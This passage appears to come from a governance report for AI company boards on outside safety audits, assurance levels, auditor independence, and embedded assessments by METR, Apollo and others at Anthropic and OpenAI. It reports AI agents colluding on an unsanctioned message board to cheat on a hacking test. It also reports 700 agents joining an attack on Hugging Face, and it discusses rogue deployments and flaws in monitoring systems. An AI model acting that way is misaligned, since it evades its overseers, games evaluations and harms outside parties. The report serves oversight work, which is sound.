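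The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It applies to the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead the board. For example, a developer might tightly control its best-known product while staff use a riskier model internally, or engineers might loosen a filter after the audit, so that customers no longer use the system the auditor examined.

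Several authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They have a stake in the idea, but they are also among the few people who have tried to do similar work.

An auditor who spends three weeks with one model can't be as confident as one who has worked inside the company for years. One proposal therefore sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures in the proposal are its own loose estimates.

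| Level | Typical access | Length and cost | What the auditor can detect | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
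| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems nobody sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
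| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 as possible dates, but only if significant investment began soon. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control, and they think governments might one day need it to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

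A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Directors should be careful about relying on the lower levels. AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it, and the authors concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. In the invented internal audit, nine emergency updates never entered the approval system. An AAL-2 auditor who sampled only that system would have missed them too.

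Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop a level when one of those conditions changes. The field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger this.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Organisations that assess AI models now get most of their money from philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues insist that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but admit that this is not enough. An auditor that the company can replace next year still has a reason to soften this year's report. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit put both fees at risk.

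Proposed standards would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. They would also keep auditing separate from consulting and impose a cooling-off period on people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that assessors should keep full editorial control of their reports. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings it dislikes.

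An audit firm should also avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in an industry with so few companies. If a firm worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord and earned the same from each, each would supply about 17% of its income.

Strict rules would also exclude people the field can hardly spare. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist evaluators and government institutes together had only a few hundred staff working on frontier AI, and many experts own shares in developers. As a compromise, they would let shareholders who disclose their holdings work on part of an audit but not lead the audit.

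Someone other than the audited company could pay for the audit. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk they have covered. A regulator could run a fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money, with their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, making the first payment. A pool would stop any one company from threatening its assessor's income. But if the Forum also chose the assessors, developers could collectively favour lenient ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to its members' internal ones, for use "where appropriate".

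Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at AAL-3 to be paid by someone other than the company they audit, but do not choose a payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. The accord's signatories have instead agreed to hire their own auditors by 31 December.

### Third-party compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes a narrower check, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. A separate "adequacy review" would assess whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the paper came out.

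No single type of firm has all the skills an audit needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to review compliance and protect secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR have that experience, but had not previously done a compliance review. Security firms understand computer systems better than they understand how companies make decisions. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, though this confidentiality may help the company more than the public. One proposal is to hire a Big Four firm with specialists as subcontractors, although sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible for mistakes.

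Reviewers could draw on the four kinds of information that Gomez and colleagues later described for internal auditors, from organisation charts to technical logs. More access makes the findings more reliable but creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Staff may withhold information in interviews if they fear retaliation.

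The reviewer then has to turn the framework into something they can grade. The easiest method is to grade each promise as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant, but a vague promise leaves a lot to interpretation.

Alternatively, the company can break each promise down into controls, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. In one of the paper's examples, the company promises to keep a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, accurate after release. This promise has five controls, including two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release, and the reviewer marks each one yes or no. A company could get five yeses and still have an inaccurate safety case if nobody at those meetings questioned it.

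Reviewers can also grade a process's maturity on a five-level scale from improvised to best in class. Homewood and colleagues think a compliance review probably doesn't need to go this far. They combine the other choices into three packages.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
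| Evidence | High-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes | Those, written procedures and staff interviews | All four kinds, including technical records |
| Grading | Each promise as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result; key outsiders get a summary | A summary; key outsiders get detailed results |
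| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The minimalist package would do little for a board. The reviewer would mostly read documents that directors have already seen, and the company could announce the review without disclosing the result, so customers might assume it had passed. The more ambitious package is a better place to start, and the authors think leading developers could manage it in their first review.

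### What existing certificates leave out

Many technology companies already pay for outside assurance. SOC 2 reports follow criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. The table compares both with the two proposals and ISAE 3000.

| Type of work | Question it answers | Where the criteria come from | Who sees the details |
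|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 engagement | Whatever the parties agree on | Any source, if the auditor finds them suitable | The intended users |
| SOC 2 report | Are a service's controls for security, and sometimes for privacy and other subjects, well designed and working? | The accountants' institute; the company designs its own controls | Mostly customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Does the company manage AI in the way the standard requires? | The standard; the company justifies which of its listed controls apply | Mostly the company; the certificate is public |
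| Compliance review | Does the company follow its safety framework? | The company | The board and management |
| Frontier AI audit | Are the company's claims true and its practices good enough? | Company policy, law and industry practice | The board and executives, and in some cases regulators |

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, auditors check that it has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects problems. These are good habits for a developer, but the auditors do not decide whether a test of a model's biological-weapons capabilities is hard enough or whether the company should have released a model. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the auditors' competence, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025.

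A SOC 2 report covers only the system the company describes in it, which could include the service customers use but not the research computers that hold unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn about this gap because a thief who steals a model's files can run the model without the product's safeguards.

Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. It also mostly leaves out internal use of unreleased models. Directors who see certificates in a board paper should ask which systems each one covers.

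### Auditing a company against its own promises

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, has criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A compliance reviewer would take over the grading, but the company would still write the test, so a clean result would show only that the company had kept its own commitments.

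Reviews could reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that ten biologists will test each model, but only nine test one release. Another promises "appropriate" testing and has one employee spend an afternoon on it. The first developer would fail its review, while the second might pass.

Homewood and colleagues accept that reviewing very vague promises could become box-ticking. They suggest that reviewers list the promises that need a clearer definition, and that companies replace optional wording with conditions. For example, a company that now says it "may" consult outside experts would state when it must. They also argue that consistency with a framework has value, because frameworks exist to keep risk acceptable and research suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law.

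Brundage and colleagues agree that checking trivial claims achieves little, so they would have auditors also check companies against the law and industry best practice. This answers the objection in principle, but those criteria barely exist. They note that regulations generally require companies to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with a section requiring them to publish a framework. Even a compulsory audit could therefore end up testing a company against a framework it wrote itself.

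Under ISAE 3000, a company may write its own criteria, but the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable before accepting the work. An auditor who took this requirement seriously would refuse to give an opinion on whether testing was "appropriate" until the company defined the term.

The objection applies much more strongly to clean results than to failures. If a reviewer finds that researchers skipped a promised test, the board has learned something important even if the framework is poor. Directors who want to rely on a clean result also need a review of whether the framework is adequate.

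### Reporting to management or to the board committee

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee responsible for safety should review an assessor's findings and oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and the relevant executives.

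The case for reporting findings to management first is strongest when assessors work inside the company all year, as Charnock and colleagues propose. Assessors might find small flaws every week, and an engineer can fix a security hole long before a committee meets. But somebody has to decide which findings are serious. If the senior employee decides, the committee again depends on management's judgement, and that employee may be responsible for the control that failed. The assessor could decide instead. The committee could also receive a dated list of every finding, showing whether management has fixed it.

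Who should receive a serious audit finding depends on what each oversight body can do. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's trust can only advise or change part of the board, so a serious finding at Anthropic should go to the trust and the board's safety and risk committee at the same time.

Directors also need to control the hiring of the auditor. If management hires the auditor and agrees the scope without them, they may never learn which subjects management left out. In the United States, the audit committee of a listed company must appoint, pay and oversee the firm that audits the company's accounts, and the firm reports directly to the committee. No equivalent rule covers safety audits, but a safety committee could adopt the same arrangement. Management would still see a draft to correct factual errors, and the auditor would keep a record of management's objections.

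## What outside assessors have been allowed to see

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, took part in most of the best-documented outside assessments of frontier developers in 2026. It studied four companies in the spring, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach in the summer, and had six people working inside Anthropic by mid-October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. These outsiders have seen far more than ordinary customers do, including unreleased models and the reasoning those models write out. But the companies set the limits on this access, and it is mostly unclear whether any board committee was involved.

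### One month at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR also used its own tests, public sources, and incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

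METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

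The report is useful to directors because METR assessed whole companies rather than one model at release, so the conclusion covers models that customers may never see. Its main drawback is its age, since METR published it on 19 May, about nine weeks after the window closed. A week after publication, an OpenAI team saw the first signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. The breach did not quite meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself as part of a test. Still, a director who read METR's conclusion in May would have had good reason to ask how quickly OpenAI would notice agents that got out.

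The companies could not veto the report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit work for approval. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

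METR also published a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. If they had, METR would have "qualified" the statement, as accountants do when they give an opinion with a stated exception. The statement helps readers, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without a qualification or a note.

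Any company could also have left the project for any reason, without public notice, before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies that expect an embarrassing result can leave quietly, the published assessments will make the industry look better than it is.

METR says it accepted these terms because it needs good working relationships with developers. For the same reason, it objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out such claims is reasonable, but directors would probably have wanted the comparisons.

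METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. So a developer can't punish METR for a harsh report by cutting its fee, but it can refuse to take part in the next assessment.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was much narrower. Two METR researchers carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had only two days on site at first. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

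OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and gave three investigators about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the agents' raw reasoning (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). To read all the records on site, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later complained that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

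The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. The attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined, grew out of this cheating.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using such message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators examined almost no data from either period. Their agreement with OpenAI also left out three questions that a board would want answered:

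- Did the safeguards work?
- How far did the security breach go?
- Were OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs any good?

The investigators took no payment. OpenAI used their findings in its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims. METR and Redwood confirmed only part of what the agents did, but a director who saw the two reports side by side might assume they had confirmed OpenAI's account.

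Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, dismisses the work as "not exactly a complete study". Greenblatt thanks OpenAI for the data and thinks sharing it set an excellent precedent. Both views are fair, because outside investigators rarely get to read the reasoning of agents that took part in a real attack, but these investigators were allowed to answer only one question about it.

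METR has also helped test the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the testers found weaknesses at both. The OpenAI exercise, again with Redwood, ran from 21 July to 11 August under stricter publication terms than those for the spring report. OpenAI received the full 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the assessors could not then disclose independently. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. A committee could ask for the full report and have someone test the fixes.

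### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

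OpenAI soon set out its own terms, naming four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The company wants time to fix any problem before an assessor publishes it. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, provided there is a deadline so that the company can't put off bad news indefinitely.

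The negotiations that followed were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Assessors may need those secrets to judge how dangerous a model is. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

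The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. CNA reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly criticise the redactions without revealing what they cover.

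METR is the only assessor with these rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, assessors do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
- In the highest tier, they have similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

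SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic controls publication of its findings. It is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most serious risks. Anthropic has published no such restriction on METR. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

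CNA reports that even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model's internal structure). UA.News reports instead that Anthropic may remove these from METR's publications, which is a weaker restriction. The difference matters because in the spring METR relied partly on information about architecture to conclude that the most capable models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. If METR can't see a new model's architecture, it may have to take Anthropic's word on whether that is still true.

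Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell is probably right about the workload, but a more basic problem with the comparison is that Anthropic can choose its assessors and send them away, which a bank can't do with its inspectors.

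### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme offers assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, partly trained models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments mainly as evaluations of its frontier models. The new programme also covers how models behave during training and inside the company.

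| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work against their developers, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
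| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed | Unclear | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's work comes closest to an audit, because it starts from specific claims and checks them against evidence. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. Transluce and OpenAI hope to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would then learn how test results affect release decisions, which is what a board most needs an outsider to examine.

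Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix faults in training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This looks like contract work to thezvi, who also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their announced work leaves out the company's tests for biological and chemical weapons risks, although the White House accord covers those risks. OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the accord. They probably do, but a committee that relied only on these agreements would have no outside opinion on some of the worst dangers.

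### Whom the assessors may talk to

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio.

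This rule would probably deter the people an assessor most needs to meet from coming forward. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a problem is unlikely to raise it with an assessor if the company will hear about the conversation first. The dismissal in October of three safety researchers, one of whom says he lost his job over his communication with METR, makes engineers even less likely to speak up.

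None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She considers interviews important because staff can tell outsiders what they are missing. Similarly, if a log shows that somebody dismissed an alert, the messages around it could show whether that person was careless, overworked or under orders.

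OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. Its Slack contains customer information, personnel matters and legal advice as well as safety discussions, and AI companies worry that assessors could take secrets to competitors. But OpenAI could give assessors access to the channels its safety teams use and keep the rest closed.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and detection. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

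A stricter rule applies to what staff say. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the company calls this attestation) or if Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that nobody read the alerts from a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to prove this from the monitor's records. But if the engineer says a manager told the team to stop raising objections, there may be no record, and Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

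Good auditors don't rely on a single interview either, since employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. They would normally look for a second witness, but Apollo has to choose its witnesses from a list that OpenAI controls. The three dismissed researchers think this makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

The table compares the four assessments with the clearest published terms.

| | METR's spring report | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
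|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk of rogue deployments at four companies | What agents did from 7 to 13 July | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models working against their developers |
| People and time | One-month window; time on site unclear | Three people, six days on site | Six people; length unclear | Six people, four months |
| Access | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | About 1,300 records with raw reasoning; some staff | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Agreed models and data; approved staff |
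| Payment | None | None | None, under METR's policy | Unclear |
| Company's control over publication | Approved the use of non-public information; no veto | Unclear | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute; no veto | Redactions that Apollo can explain; attestation of staff's statements |
| Who gets the findings | Each company privately, then the public | OpenAI and the public | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |

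Assessors' rights to discuss redactions have improved over the year. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions to their report on monitoring. Apollo will be able to explain how redactions affect its findings, and METR can openly challenge Anthropic's redactions. These rights make it much harder for a company to hide a bad reason for a redaction, and they do little harm to a company whose reason is good.

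### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to "quietly walk back". His former colleague Mikita Balesni says he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening, given Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

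Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can request official statements about what they learned informally.

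thezvi welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the assessors are credible, but concludes that it does not meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord without mentioning what Altman had promised in September. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, finds METR's assignment extremely narrow but regards the four projects as reasonable first steps.

The critics are right about the pledge. Unlike OpenAI's employees, the assessors can't read internal messages or talk to staff without asking permission. The lack of standards doesn't explain this difference, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI could still keep its pledge in a later phase. Anthropic's arrangement is also unproven, since most of what is publicly known about it comes from Anthropic. METR's assessments will be the first real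 test of how much METR could see and publish.

### The part played by board committees

It is unclear whether a board committee initiated any of these assessments. In its summary of the spring report, METR does not disclose who at each company read the private reports, or whether any director did. Directors at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could ask for their company's private report, which may contain details that the company kept out of the public report.

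OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was reportedly overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face breach, so it may have read the investigators' findings early. Greenblatt's account does not mention the committee. It is not publicly known whether the committee chose METR and Redwood or approved limiting them to seven days of data. If it did approve that limit, it gave up its best chance of an independent answer about the warnings in May and June.

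Neither Boise State Public Radio nor thezvi, who quotes at length from the companies' announcements, mentions a role for the committee in the November agreements. The committee would be a better judge of disputes over redactions and attestation than the managers whose work the assessors are examining. It could also receive each report unredacted the same day as management.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can reportedly approve outside reviewers. But the accounts of METR's new role do not mention whether the trust or the board's safety and risk committee approved METR, or whether either will receive METR's findings directly. CNA reports that experts are concerned about the companies choosing their own assessors. Anthropic could partly address this concern by letting the trust decide whether METR stays. The two members of the safety and risk committee could also meet the METR team every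 quarter without managers present and ask what the team had requested but not received.

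## What published reports let boards and outsiders verify

Developers also publish safety documents. Anthropic issues a risk report every few months, OpenAI and Google release safety documents with their new models, and in September 2026 OpenAI adopted a policy for disclosing incidents. Management writes all of these, but they can still add to a board paper because executives have reason to take more care with a public statement. People who know the facts can contradict it, and regulators can punish the company if it is misleading.

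### How publication can help a board

A published statement gives directors some assurance if it is specific enough to be wrong, if someone outside management could discover an error, and if the company would suffer for it.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for testing the filters that stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. By 1 January 2027, its own method of finding weaknesses had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October 2026.

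The goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, so Anthropic could have visibly failed to meet it. But Anthropic did the comparison itself, and outsiders would struggle to repeat it. Anthropic also says that such goals are not hard commitments, so it might suffer little more than embarrassment if it missed one. A director could ask for the comparison and have an outside specialist check it.

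### Who writes and approves Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either by acting against the company's intentions or by automating research.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They must "promptly" send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2025 version of the policy required them to send these before going ahead, so directors and trustees may now learn of a decision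 after the company has acted on it.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if a major role in the case for proceeding is played by "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Management drafts the report, so it has a lot of influence over how prominent that argument is.

At least 200 employees receive the full report, and they may be best placed to spot a false statement in it. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on such reports.

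These documents have mattered more since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the company had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Directors and outsiders must therefore judge Anthropic's reasoning instead of checking whether it kept a fairly simple promise.

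### When an outsider must review them

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the scaling officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

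A heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability threshold needs no outside review. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it acknowledged in February that ruling this out under an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. It had not requested one when Anthropic published its August report. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If a model has crossed the research threshold, Anthropic will have to commission a review of the next significantly redacted report that covers the model.

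Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information. But they can receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment, so directors might wait 37 days for an independent opinion on a decision management has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report. A committee could insist on this for any model that management wants to use more widely inside the company.

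The policy also calls for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a risk report on time, but would not assess whether the report was correct.

### What METR disputed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports even though the policy did not require it. The first was a pilot report on the risk that models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw the redacted passages and considered the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). It also obtained further evidence by questioning staff. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

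The next report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which is the likelihood that it would detect a badly behaved model. If the sensitivity is low, a clean result provides little reassurance.

METR then reviewed the section on models that automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It drew partly on evidence from its previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR updated its review to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make, and said it expected the public report to include them. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and explained the differences.

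Both versions are useful to a board because directors who read only the corrected report would not know how weak the original argument was. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by October METR had questioned Anthropic's methods for assessing risk but still agreed that the risk was low. Directors should take both parts of that opinion seriously, because a weak argument that reaches a correct conclusion about one model may fail for the next.

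### The mistake in the February report

Anthropic's most serious known error was in a different part of the February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters that block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and neither were the usual logs of suspicious activity. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

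Anthropic disclosed this in August. It admitted that in February it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

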